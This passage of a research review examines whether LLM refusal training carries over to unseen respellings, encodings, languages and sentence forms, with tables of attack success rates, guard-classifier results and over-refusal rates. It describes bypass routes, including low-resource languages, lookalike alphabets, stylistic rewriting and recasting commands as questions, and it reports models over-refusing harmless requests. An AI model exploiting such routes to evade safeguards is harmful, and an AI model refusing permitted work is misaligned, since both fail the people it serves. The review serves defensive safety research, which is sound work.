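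| Situation | 1 variant | 4 variants | 9 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cues, as strong as meaning | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Separate cues, three times as strong | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| One extra cue shared by all; held-out form has it | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| One extra cue shared by all; held-out form lacks it | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The last two rows are for a new member of a trained family and for a new family. A developer who tested only on new members would see scores approaching 1 and might conclude that the model had learned to refuse based on meaning. On a new family, the score could not exceed 0.5, no matter how many similar variants the developer added.

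Adding harmless requests with the same cues to the training data would change the result. Training would push their scores to zero, which would force the cue weights to zero and make the score depend only on meaning. This fits Xue and colleagues' success with harmless examples that resembled the harmful ones.

Real language models are not linear, and they may represent meaning less clearly in an unfamiliar form, so the numbers in the table are illustrations, not forecasts. Experiments can still test the two predictions. If refusal follows meaning, the transferred share should be close to 1 even for new families that the model can read. If refusal follows cues, the share should be high for close relatives of the training variants but near zero for new families. A fair test would also measure comprehension and over-refusal in the held-out form.

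## Does training on encoded or respelled requests cover other encodings?

An experiment by Long and colleagues bears on these predictions. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model, on each of eight rule-based respellings, then tested every copy on all eight.

Each training set contained 300 harmful requests paired with refusals, 50 from each of six categories of harm. It also contained 810 ordinary questions with answers, in the same respelling, to discourage the model from refusing everything written that way. Long and colleagues used low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If W is the grid of weights in one layer, the corrected grid is

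$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r}}\,BA$$

Here B has only r columns and A has only r rows, so their product has the same shape as W but far fewer adjustable numbers. The constant α scales the correction, and both r and α were 16. A layer with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has about 67 million weights, but its correction has only about 262,000 adjustable numbers.

After training on one respelling, the attack success rate was between 1 and 8 per cent for that respelling and between 23 and 75 per cent for the other seven. Long and colleagues conclude that the effects of safety fine-tuning are largely confined to the patterns seen in training.

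### Comparing the results with the untuned model

These figures show that training on a respelling protects against it much better than training on a different one does. Judging whether training on a different one helps at all requires knowing how often the model answered before any of this fine-tuning. The same paper tests another defence on the untuned model and reports both the attack success rate with that defence and the change from the rate without it, so the untuned rates in the table are calculated from those two numbers. The transferred share uses the average result from the seven copies trained on other respellings.

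| Respelling | Untuned model | Trained on a different respelling: range (average) | Trained on this respelling | Transferred share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 42–51% (46%) | 2% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 64% | 26–37% (32%) | 2% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 78% | 28–40% (35%) | 4% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 84% | 23–29% (26%) | 3% | 0.72 |
| 5 | 76% | 41–51% (47%) | 6% | 0.42 |
| 6 | 49% | 47–53% (50%) | 8% | −0.02 |
| 7 | 54% | 65–72% (69%) | 2% | −0.28 |
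| 8 | 24% | 68–75% (72%) | 1% | −2.08 |

For respellings 1 to 5, the copies trained on something else answered far fewer harmful requests than the untuned model did, and the transferred share is roughly a half. The attack success rate hardly changed for respelling 6, rose somewhat for respelling 7, and went from the lowest of the eight to the highest for respelling 8. Averaged over all eight, it fell from 65 to 47 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent after direct training. The overall transferred share is therefore 0.29, but the results vary too much for this average to describe any one respelling well.

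The shares are rough estimates because it isn't clear that the tuned and untuned models received the same test requests, or the same number of attempts at each. Long and colleagues also don't give the size of the test set for the tuned models. If every untuned rate in the table were 10 points too high, the shares for the first five respellings would still be between 0.32 and 0.68. A harder or easier set of requests would normally move all eight rates in the same direction, so it would not easily explain why five fell and two rose.

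### Why similarity explains so little

Which respelling the model had trained on made little difference to its results on the others. In the vision experiments, by contrast, how much augmentation helped with an unseen corruption depended largely on whether the training set contained something like it. The table shows a narrow range for each test respelling, but the averages run from 26 to 72 per cent. Differences between the test respellings account for about 97 per cent of the variation among the 56 results for untrained respellings, and the remaining 3 per cent includes any effect of the choice of training respelling. Results for the same test respelling typically differ from their average by about 3 points, which is what chance alone would produce with 300 independent requests.

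There is weak evidence that some respellings are similar to each other. Training on respelling 2 helped with respelling 3 more than training on any other respelling did, and the reverse was also true. Respellings 1 and 4 showed the same pattern. The extra benefit was only 3 to 8 points, though, and random rankings would produce 0.6 such pairs on average, compared with the two found here.

A general increase in refusal would explain the narrow ranges better. Fine-tuning on any 300 refusals may make a model more likely to refuse harmful requests in any form it can read, and the particular respelling may add little. Long and colleagues report no control that would test this, such as another copy of the model fine-tuned on the same 300 refusals and 810 answers in plain English and tested on all eight respellings. If that copy also answered about a quarter of the requests in respelling 4, the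 large fall there would not be due to training on respelled text.

Reading ability may explain why some respellings improved and others got worse. The untuned model answered the five that improved most often, at least 64 per cent of the time, so it could evidently read them. It answered the other three less often, perhaps because it sometimes misread the requests. Fine-tuning on 810 respelled questions may have made the model better at reading respelled text, or more willing to respond to it, so that it began answering requests that had previously failed for reasons other than their harmfulness. GPT-4.1 mini changed in this way in Li and colleagues' experiment, once it had learned to read their encoding. This explanation remains a guess without a comprehension test on ordinary questions in each respelling.

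*Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) reports that refusal training on one encoding also lowered attack success on an unseen encoding, though by less than on the trained one and with some loss of helpfulness.

### Training on seven respellings, and on close variants

Long and colleagues also trained one copy on respellings 2 to 8 together and tested it on respelling 1, much as the 2018 vision study had left out one type of noise. The attack success rate was between 2 and 7 per cent on the seven trained respellings and 76 per cent on the one left out. With the same untuned rate as before, the transferred share is

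$$\frac{93-76}{93-2}\approx 0.19$$

This is lower than the 42 to 51 per cent for respelling 1 after training on any one of the seven alone. More variety appears to have made refusal carry over less, which is the opposite of what the simple linear model in the previous section predicted.

That model scored meaning and cues separately and added the results. A neural network can also learn a rule that combines the two, such as refusing only when a request is both harmful and written in a trained respelling. It would then refuse the 300 harmful training requests and answer the 810 ordinary questions, just as a network that refused all harmful requests would. The harmless questions rule out refusing everything in the respelling, but they don't rule out this narrower rule. Training on seven respellings only adds more forms to the rule.

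The amount of training may matter too. If Long and colleagues pooled the seven training sets, this copy had seven times as many examples as the others, and so more chances to learn exactly which forms called for a refusal. Brief training might raise refusal in general, while longer training might restrict it to the trained forms. Testing the model at intervals during training would show whether refusal on the left-out respelling first rises and then falls. The result comes from only one copy and one left-out respelling, which was also the one the untuned model answered most often.

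Too little capacity in the low-rank correction is an unlikely explanation, because the copy trained on seven respellings did about as well on each of them as the copy trained on that one alone.

In the last part of the experiment, Long and colleagues gave a copy trained on respelling 1 harmful requests in four close variants, which kept the structure of the rule and changed only a small detail. By most definitions this is a new-member test, and it should be easier than transfer to a respelling built differently. The copy answered 98, 94, 90 and 75 per cent of the requests. They don't report how often the untuned model answered in these variants, but if it answered about as often as in respelling 1, the average transferred share is only 0.04.

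This is hard to reconcile with the earlier results. According to the table, training on respelling 1 came with a fall from 84 to 23 per cent on respelling 4, which follows a different rule, yet the same training seems to have given almost no protection against the closest variants of respelling 1. If protection depended on similarity, those variants should have benefited more than respelling 4, and a general increase in refusal should have covered them too. The model may have learned to recognise one exact detail of respelling 1 and treated its absence as a sign that it could answer. Or the tests may have differed in some unreported way, which would also make the large falls in the table less certain.

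Long and colleagues are therefore right about the practical danger. An attacker who knew which respelling a developer had trained on could apparently defeat the training with a trivial change. But "confined to the trained pattern" is too simple an account of the cause, because the model's behaviour also changed a great deal, for better or worse, on most of the respellings it had not trained on. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment covers only one model and one method of fine-tuning.

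### Refusals of harmless text in an encoding

Long and colleagues included harmless questions in training but don't report how many of them the tuned models refused. Zhang and colleagues' work on lookalike characters shows how much can go unnoticed without that figure.

They tested three successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The table shows how often the first and last versions refused.

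| | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, lookalike characters | Harmless, lookalike characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 100% | 45% | 99% | 79% |
| Last stage | 96% | 16% | 94% | 48% |

The refusal rate for harmful requests in lookalike characters fell slightly, by too little to distinguish from chance. But the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, which Zhang and colleagues call the harm gap, rose from 20 to 46 points in lookalike characters. In plain text it rose by about as much, from 55 to 80 points, so the harm gap in lookalike characters remained about 35 points lower than in plain text.

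Tülu's developers had added harmless examples to reduce over-refusal, and this evidently reduced it on encoded text too. The training data may have contained some unusual characters, so this isn't a clean test of a held-out encoding. Still, the result makes the missing control in Long and colleagues' experiment more important, because ordinary safety training may change how a model responds to encodings it wasn't designed to cover. It also shows that an improvement can carry over in full to encoded requests while the model still does much worse on them than on plain ones.

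Success with one encoding does not reliably predict success with another, even when the two look alike. Zhang and colleagues repeated their tests with a decorative bold alphabet. Like the lookalike characters, it replaces ordinary letters with others that a person can easily read. Llama-3.1-8B had refused nearly every request in lookalike characters, but in the bold alphabet it refused 59 per cent of the harmful requests and 41 per cent of the harmless ones.

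In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Mistral-7B refused every request written in the bold alphabet, harmful or harmless, because it could not decode any of the text. Two of their other encodings were unreadable to all four models they tested. Researchers who test held-out encodings without checking whether the model can read them could mistake its inability to read for successful transfer.

### Altered spellings in toxicity detection

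Researchers have tested transfer between altered spellings more fully in detecting toxic comments, which is a simpler task than deciding whether to refuse a request. Kang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations*, altered online comments in nine ways. Seven changed the words, for example by repeating or removing letters, and two put extra text in front of the comment. Half of the comments were toxic, and the researchers altered the harmless half in the same way, so a classifier could not succeed by treating any alteration as a sign of toxicity.

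Nine copies of BERT, a small language model from 2018, were each fine-tuned on one alteration and tested on all nine. The copies scored between 80 and 93 per cent on the alteration they were trained on, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The table shows results for some pairs of alterations, with each one used in turn for training and for testing.

| Alterations A and B | Trained on A, tested on B | Trained on B, tested on A |
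|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant words in front; a claim of authority in front | 92% | 90% |
| Swapped letters; missing letters | 80% | 81% |
| Inserted characters; missing letters | 62% | 80% |
| Repeated letters; inserted characters | 50% | 74% |
| Repeated letters; masked letters | 50% | 76% |

Similarity matters in these results. Training the classifier on either of the two alterations that add text in front prepared it almost perfectly for the other, while training on any of the seven that change words left it at 50 or 51 per cent on those two. This is closer to the pattern for image corruptions than to the one for the eight respellings.

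But transfer often worked much better in one direction than in the other. Training on inserted characters helped a lot with repeated letters, but training on repeated letters didn't help with inserted characters. Distance can't explain this, because it is the same in both directions. The copy trained on repeated letters scored between 50.0 and 50.8 per cent on every other alteration. On a balanced test, a score of exactly 50 per cent usually means that the classifier gave every comment the same label, either passing all of the toxic comments or flagging all of the harmless ones.

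As with noise and blur in vision, a single copy could handle all nine alterations when trained on them together, averaging 86 per cent, slightly better than the specialists' 85 per cent average on their own alterations. These figures don't give a transferred share, because the researchers did not train the same classifier on unaltered comments for comparison. They also kept only altered comments that fooled an existing detector, so the test is harder than everyday moderation would be.

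Developers who can't rely on transfer could instead retrain a detector whenever a new alteration appears. The 2024 study simulated this by training one copy of its detector on the nine alterations in turn. At the end, it was 92 per cent accurate on the last alteration but only 54 per cent on the first. Mixing stored examples of earlier alterations into later training raised accuracy on the first to 83 per cent.

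In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), a team overlapping with the earlier one, tried to make the alterations look more alike to the detector. A large language model noted what each altered comment might mean and which parts might be toxic, and the detector combined these notes with the comment. After training on all nine alterations in turn, the detector was 86.5 per cent accurate, compared with 82.0 per cent without the notes. The gain fits the idea that meaning can link different surface forms, although all nine forms were in the training data.

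They also tested the detector on comments from the web that people had disguised. It did better on these after training on roughly 20 to 60 per cent of the artificially altered data than after training on all of it. They attribute this to the artificial alterations being more extreme than the ones people use. Training on more examples from a fixed list of alterations therefore did not always help with text from outside that list.

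### A small safety classifier and a large one

Some systems use a separate safety classifier to label requests as harmful or harmless before or after the main model responds. In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) tried to teach two such classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 (8 billion weights) and a version of DeBERTa (435 million), to recognise harmful text in a standard computer encoding. They had trained the DeBERTa model to imitate Llama-Guard-3, using extra harmful requests written by a language model.

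The encoded data consisted of only 25 harmful requests with responses. Lee and colleagues mixed these with ordinary safety data and fine-tuned both classifiers for 200 steps. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which reaches 1 when a classifier ranks every harmful item above every harmless one. Both classifiers started below 0.5 on the encoded data. The small classifier rose above 0.9 and stayed above 0.8 on the ordinary data, but the large one still had difficulty with the encoded text.

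DeBERTa and Llama-Guard-3 differ in design as well as size, so their results don't show that small classifiers adapt more easily. DeBERTa reads a text in both directions at once, whereas Llama-Guard-3 is built to predict the next word. In a separate comparison on ordinary safety benchmarks, Lee and colleagues found that a next-word model of about DeBERTa's size scored 0.71 on average, against 0.84 for DeBERTa. Llama-Guard-3 might also have needed a different learning rate or more training steps.

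The experiment used only one encoding, so it can't show whether the small classifier learned to read encoded text or only to recognise that encoding. Lee and colleagues mention a separate test portion for the ordinary data but not for the 25 encoded examples, so the classifier may have scored highly partly because it had memorised those examples. They also mention no harmless text in the encoding. If there was none, a classifier that flagged everything encoded would have scored just as well, and it would also block harmless encoded messages.

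## Does safety training in some languages carry over to languages left out?

Pretraining data contains almost no text in an invented respelling, but it may contain billions of words of Spanish or Korean. If refusal depends on what a request means, it should carry over between languages more easily than between the encodings in the last section.

People often confuse two questions. The first is how well a model refuses in other languages after safety training that was mostly in English. The second is whether adding translated safety data in some languages also improves refusal in languages still left out. Refusal rates by language are only loose evidence on the first question, because developers may have included more languages than they report. Answering the second requires testing the same model before and after training on the translated data, in languages that the training omitted.

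### Refusal rates by language

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful requests from English into 13 other languages and sent them to three open models. They translated the responses back into English and used the WildGuard classifier to check whether each one complied. The table shows compliance rates for some of the languages.

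| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found much the same with 385 other requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with all of them in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria, and Qwen2.5-7B complied with 75 per cent. Yoruba is a low-resource language, meaning that little text in it is available for training.

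But *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested the same Llama model and found that it gave harmful answers to only 20 per cent of Yoruba requests, not far above its average of 16 per cent across 59 languages. The requests were different, which may explain some of the gap between the two studies. The scoring also differed. Neuwinger and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model complied in an unsafe way, whereas Ifebi and colleagues counted every response that WildGuard did not label a refusal. If the model misreads a Yoruba request and gives an irrelevant reply, only Ifebi and colleagues count the attack as successful. Much of their high figure for Yoruba may therefore come from confused replies, which are failures to refuse but give an attacker little help.

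Neuwinger and colleagues also tested newer and larger open models on 200 harmful English requests and versions of them in many other languages.

| Model | Harmful answers, English originals | Harmful answers, translated versions | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
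| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

The best of these models have almost closed the gap on direct requests, and Qwen3.5 did so without refusing many harmless ones. Olmo would look perfectly safe if tested only in English. Llama did worse in English than in translation. The translations also change some details of the content, so language may not account for the whole difference. The last column probably overstates over-refusal, because safety experts who reviewed a sample agreed with only 65 per cent of the "harmless" labels.

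### Training in English alone

The clearest early success was in a related task, reducing toxic output. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) found that training models to prefer the less toxic of two English continuations of a text reduced toxicity in 17 languages. For mGPT, a multilingual model, the probability of a toxic output dropped from 46.8 to 3.9 per cent. Toxicity also fell in Llama 2 and Llama 3, whose pretraining was mostly in English. The reduction was smallest in Hindi, Korean and Czech, and the models' writing became less fluent and less varied.

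Continuing a text politely is easier than deciding which requests to decline, since a general shift in tone may be enough. *One Anchor for All* (2026), which comes closer to testing refusal, reports that safety training on English data improved safety in unseen languages for models that take images as well as text. The training changed only neurons that seemed to matter for safety in several languages at once. Because other languages helped determine what the English data could change, the result does not quite show the effect of English training alone.

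Damage to refusal can also spread between languages. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. Its refusals of harmful requests fell by 9 points in Swahili, which was not in the data. An automatic classifier flagged 5 per cent of its Korean answers to harmful requests before fine-tuning and 18 per cent afterwards. The increase was just as large without the Korean examples.

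### The distillation study

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the second question in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned three smaller models on the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 safety-related prompts in English, Chinese, Spanish, French, German, Japanese, Arabic, Russian, Bengali and Hindi. This is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a "student" model (here, each smaller model) learns to imitate a "teacher" (o1-mini).

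They tested the students on MultiJail, which has 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages. The training data left out six of the ten: Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese. GPT-4o labelled each response safe, unsafe or invalid. Invalid responses are those that are irrelevant or unnatural, or that show no understanding of the request.

Averaged over languages, the training raised the share of unsafe responses from 5.0 to 21.6 per cent for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7 to 8.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B. The rise for Llama-3-8B, from 12.5 to 13.9 per cent, was too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

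In Swahili and Javanese, the two low-resource languages left out, unsafe responses became more common for one student, Qwen, and less common for the other, Llama. Before training, 87 per cent of Qwen's responses in Swahili and 7.6 per cent of those in Javanese were invalid. After training, invalid responses were about 10 per cent less common, and unsafe ones had increased by a matching amount. Qwen had become better at responding in these languages but not at refusing, much as GPT-4.1 mini had after learning to read Li and colleagues' encoding. Llama's unsafe rate fell by about 3 per cent in both languages, or roughly five to ten requests in each. Its invalid responses in Javanese halved, and safe responses made up most of the difference.

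The training mostly failed to improve refusal in the trained languages, so there was little improvement to transfer, and the results don't prove that refusal doesn't transfer. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the teacher's responses, a third of which engaged with the sensitive topic at length instead of plainly declining. When they kept only the plain refusals, the unsafe rate fell to 5.9 per cent for Llama and 4.0 per cent for Qwen, both lower than before any training. Gemma's rate was 12.0 per cent, still more than twice its rate before training.

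### Incoherent answers and unreliable judges

Qwen's Swahili results also depend heavily on the scoring rule. Zhang and colleagues count only unsafe responses as successful attacks. Because 87 per cent of Qwen's responses were invalid, its attack success rate could be no higher than 13 per cent. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same test and the same judge, GPT-4o, but counts invalid responses as successful attacks. It reports an attack success rate of 95 per cent for Qwen3-8B in Swahili.

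The first rule counts nonsense as safe, while the second counts it as a failure, just like real help with a harmful request. A model can therefore look safe under the first rule because it writes nonsense. Either rule can also mislead about the effect of training. If a model becomes more fluent and more harmful, its score gets worse under the first rule but may stay the same under the second, because harmful answers have replaced nonsense. Reporting the three labels separately avoids the problem.

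The labels are less reliable in some languages. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 label the same responses from Llama. In English, GPT-4o labelled 305 responses safe and Claude labelled 307 safe. In Swahili the counts were 88 and 111, mainly because GPT-4o labelled more responses invalid. The two models' totals for all ten languages differ by less than 4 per cent in every category, so they don't show the disagreement over Swahili.

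Nikkumbh and colleagues also checked their judges against people, since two judges can agree and both be wrong. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read Tiny Aya's answers without knowing which came from the fine-tuned model. All three found more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with increases of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points. The automatic classifier had put the increase at 14.1 points. The share of the model's Korean answers to harmless prompts that it flagged also rose by 5.5 points, so the classifier was probably reacting in part to a change in how the model wrote.

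The judge became harsher as the model changed during training. If it had been equally harsh before and after, its errors would have largely cancelled when researchers subtracted one rate from the other. In Swahili, it also fell short of the team's standard of 80 per cent agreement with human labels, which it had met in English, Korean and Chinese. The Swahili check was itself weak, because the labellers worked from English translations of the answers.

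### When the training works

Qin and colleagues trained models on harmful requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them on the same six omitted languages as the distillation study. Their method uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. For a Bengali request, for example, the teacher receives both the Bengali and English versions, with instructions to reason in English and reply in Bengali. The student receives only the Bengali. Training brings the student's probabilities for each next word closer to the teacher's, so the model learns to respond to the Bengali request as it would if it also had the English version.

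The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, with invalid responses counted as successes. The last row shows accuracy on a multilingual test of general knowledge.

| Language left out | Before | Fine-tuned on written refusals | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 22.5% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Vietnamese | 13.7% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Korean | 17.5% | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Thai | 10.8% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
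| Javanese | 39.4% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Swahili | 69.5% | 50.8% | 4.1% |
| *General knowledge* | *48.2%* | *17.7%* | *48.2%* |

Even if direct training in each language could have brought the rate to zero, the transferred share for self-distillation would be 0.94 in Swahili and 0.87 in Javanese. Some of the gain in Swahili may come from more coherent writing rather than more refusal. The final Swahili rate is still impressive, because at most 4 per cent of the responses were harmful or nonsensical.

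The safety gains from ordinary fine-tuning also carried over to most of the omitted languages, but the training severely damaged the model's performance on the knowledge test. Its score of 17.7 per cent was below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four choices. Self-distillation did no such damage. It may transfer better because it ties each language to the model's existing refusals in English, although the experiment doesn't establish this. Self-distillation helped Qwen3-8B less, and that model's rate of unsafe or invalid responses in Swahili fell only from 95 to 64 per cent. Invalid responses made up 57 of those 64 points, and unsafe responses made up the other 7.

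Neuwinger and colleagues ran the largest test. They expanded 2,000 harmful requests into many variants in 44 languages, added harmless requests with similar wording, and fine-tuned three models on the result. They tested the models on a separate set of harmful requests that covered 16 more languages. The transferred share in the table is a minimum because it assumes that direct training would have reduced harmful answers to zero.

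| Model | Trained languages, before → after | Languages left out, before → after | Transferred share, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 0.79 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 0.87 |

These shares are far above the 0.29 average for Long and colleagues' respellings. Over-refusal outside English fell from 10.3 to 6.3 per cent for Apertus and rose slightly for Llama, from 4.5 to 5.3 per cent. For Olmo it rose from 2.7 to 19.8 per cent, so some of Olmo's improvement comes from refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

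The comparison also lacks a model trained on the same amount of safety data in English alone. Without one, we can't tell how much of the improvement in the omitted languages came from training on the other 43 languages and how much any further safety training would have produced. A developer deciding whether to pay for translation would want to know how much the added languages contributed.

Separate safety classifiers, often called guard models, can also work in languages they weren't trained on. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes a guard model called CultureGuard that was trained on 386,000 examples in nine languages and also worked in other languages. Another study in the review suggests translation as an alternative, since translating a text into English and then checking it for toxicity worked better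 than using a multilingual classifier for most low-resource languages.

### A shared representation of refusal

Why should training in Bengali affect Swahili at all? One proposal is that a model represents refusal in much the same way whatever the language. To test this, researchers take the average internal activity for harmful requests in a language ℓ and subtract the average for harmless ones:

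$$r_\ell=\mu_\ell^{\text{harmful}}-\mu_\ell^{\text{harmless}}$$

Wang and colleagues found that refusal directions, the directions in a model's internal activity associated with refusal, are roughly parallel across the languages in which models refuse reliably. Training that strengthens refusal along this direction in one of these languages should then strengthen it in the others.

A shared direction doesn't guarantee equal safety. Suppose a model refuses whenever a request's activity h(x) extends far enough along the direction:

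$$\hat r\cdot h(x)>\tau$$

Suppose harmful requests in English average 8 on this scale, harmless ones average 2, and the threshold τ is 5. The model will usually refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones. If the averages in another language are 4.5 and 3, harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones, but most fall below the threshold, so the model answers them. Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests were often less well separated outside English.

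Ifebi and colleagues found that for languages with moderate resources, such as Turkish and Hindi, a simple classifier could still identify harmful requests from the model's internal activity, even under conditions where the model often complied. The model had the information but didn't use it to refuse. For Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier did little better than chance in the later layers, so the information was missing or badly degraded. More refusal training might fix the problem in Turkish and Hindi, but Yoruba and Zulu may need more training text. Lemofouet and colleagues likewise conclude that most studies attribute poor transfer to uneven pretraining. They add that models often break words in these languages into small fragments, which makes the meaning harder to represent.

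Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, dispute that the direction is universal. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English direction reappears in each:

$$\text{retained}=\frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}}=\cos\theta\times\frac{\|r_\ell\|}{\|r_{\text{en}}\|}$$

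Here θ is the angle between the two directions. The measure is 100 per cent if they are identical, zero if they are at right angles and negative if they are opposed. It was below 10 per cent for nearly every combination of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27 per cent. The difference between harmful and harmless requests there was 59 per cent as large as in English, but much of it pointed in other directions, with a cosine of 0.46. The same model had a cosine of only 0.12 in Twi.

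The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues studied mostly languages with plenty of training text. They also computed each direction after discarding harmful requests that the model was unlikely to refuse, which would tend to make the directions look more alike. Oppong and colleagues examined internal activity rather than responses, so a low figure does not measure how often a model fails to refuse. It also does not rule out transfer. Hausa was one of the languages that Neuwinger and colleagues left out, yet harmful answers in it fell in all three models, from 8.7 to 3.6 per cent for Llama.

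### One family or many?

The per-language results from Neuwinger and colleagues don't fit a pattern in which an omitted language benefits most when the training data include a close relative. We would expect that pattern if languages formed many separate families for refusal.

| Language left out | Relatives in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnian | Croatian, Serbian | 20.1% → 1.7% | 10.1% → 0.9% |
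| Basque | None | 29.2% → 1.5% | 13.7% → 1.7% |
| Georgian | None | 21.3% → 2.2% | 13.7% → 1.3% |
| Zulu | Swahili | 26.9% → 6.4% | 12.4% → 9.7% |

Basque has no known relatives and Georgian has its own alphabet, yet both gained about as much as Bosnian. Zulu gained the least in Apertus, although it is related to Swahili. How well the model handles a language is a more likely explanation for these differences than kinship or script, but this test did not measure comprehension alongside refusal.

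Including a language in the training doesn't guarantee fewer harmful answers in it either. Amharic was among the 44 training languages, but Olmo's rate of harmful answers in Amharic rose from 5.8 to 23.1 per cent. The rate may have started low because Olmo, like Qwen in Swahili, couldn't respond sensibly in the language before the training.

Fine-tuning can also change refusal differently in different languages. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six small models on harmless data in nine languages. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Yet training the same model in languages other than English generally made it comply with fewer harmful requests in English. A single shared mechanism would not produce these opposite changes without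 some factor specific to each language.

On balance, safety training carries over between languages that a model handles well, but transfer is unreliable for languages it has barely learned. Good results in Catalan or Basque are therefore weak evidence that refusal will hold in Zulu, and a developer who wants to test transfer should hold out some of the model's weakest languages.

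## Do paraphrases, styles and sentence forms widen refusal?

Refusal can fail when a harmful request changes its wording, its sentence form or the style of answer it asks for, even in ordinary English, the language most models handle best. Trouble understanding a form therefore doesn't fully explain why refusal fails to carry over. As Zhou and colleagues found, a model may refuse a request in its original wording and answer it in another, and heavier rewriting weakens refusal far more. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* that 31 frontier models answered 3.8 per cent of harmful requests in their original form and 55.8 per cent after stylistic rewriting. Some of the rewriting also hid the purpose of the request, so the increase isn't due to style alone.

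### Commands, questions and other sentence forms

An early experiment suggested that the grammatical form of harmful requests in safety data matters. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 20,000 ordinary instructions and up to 2,000 harmful requests with safe responses. The model complied with harmful commands more often when the harmful requests in training were questions than when they were commands or an even mixture of the two.

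*Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) tested more forms by having a language model rewrite each of 100 harmful commands in seven other ways: as a statement, a hypothetical, a noun phrase, a question in the present, past or future tense, and a passive question. A request counted as answered if any of ten attempts produced a harmful response. All 16 chat models answered more requests in at least one other form than as commands, and the increase for a model's worst form ranged from 15 to 71 percentage points.

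The models apparently detected harm about equally well in every form. Klerings and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity for commands, and it distinguished harmful requests from similar harmless ones about 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the requests were commands. They also found an internal feature in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, that was more active for commands. When they amplified it, the model refused all 97 harmful requests in other forms that it had previously answered. Amplifying random features produced refusals in only 18 per cent of cases. But amplifying the command feature also made the model refuse between 49 and 66 per cent of the harmless requests it had answered, depending on the form. Refusal in this model seems to depend on both apparent harm and the grammar of a command.

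To test whether training data could cause this, Klerings and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of the Llama-3.1-8B base model, which had no previous safety training. They trained all three on a tenth of the Tülu 3 instruction data. One received no safety examples, another safety examples written as commands, and the third safety examples in all eight forms. Safety examples made up only 1 per cent of the data, to limit over-refusal.

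The copy trained on commands is a real held-out test because its safety data left out the other seven forms. The copy trained on all eight can stand in for direct training, which makes it possible to calculate a transferred share.

| Form of the test request | No safety data | Safety data as commands | Safety data in all eight forms | Transferred share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% | (trained form) |
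| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% | 1.10 |
| Future question | 76% | 40% | 11% | 0.55 |
| Present question | 69% | 38% | 10% | 0.53 |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% | 0.43 |
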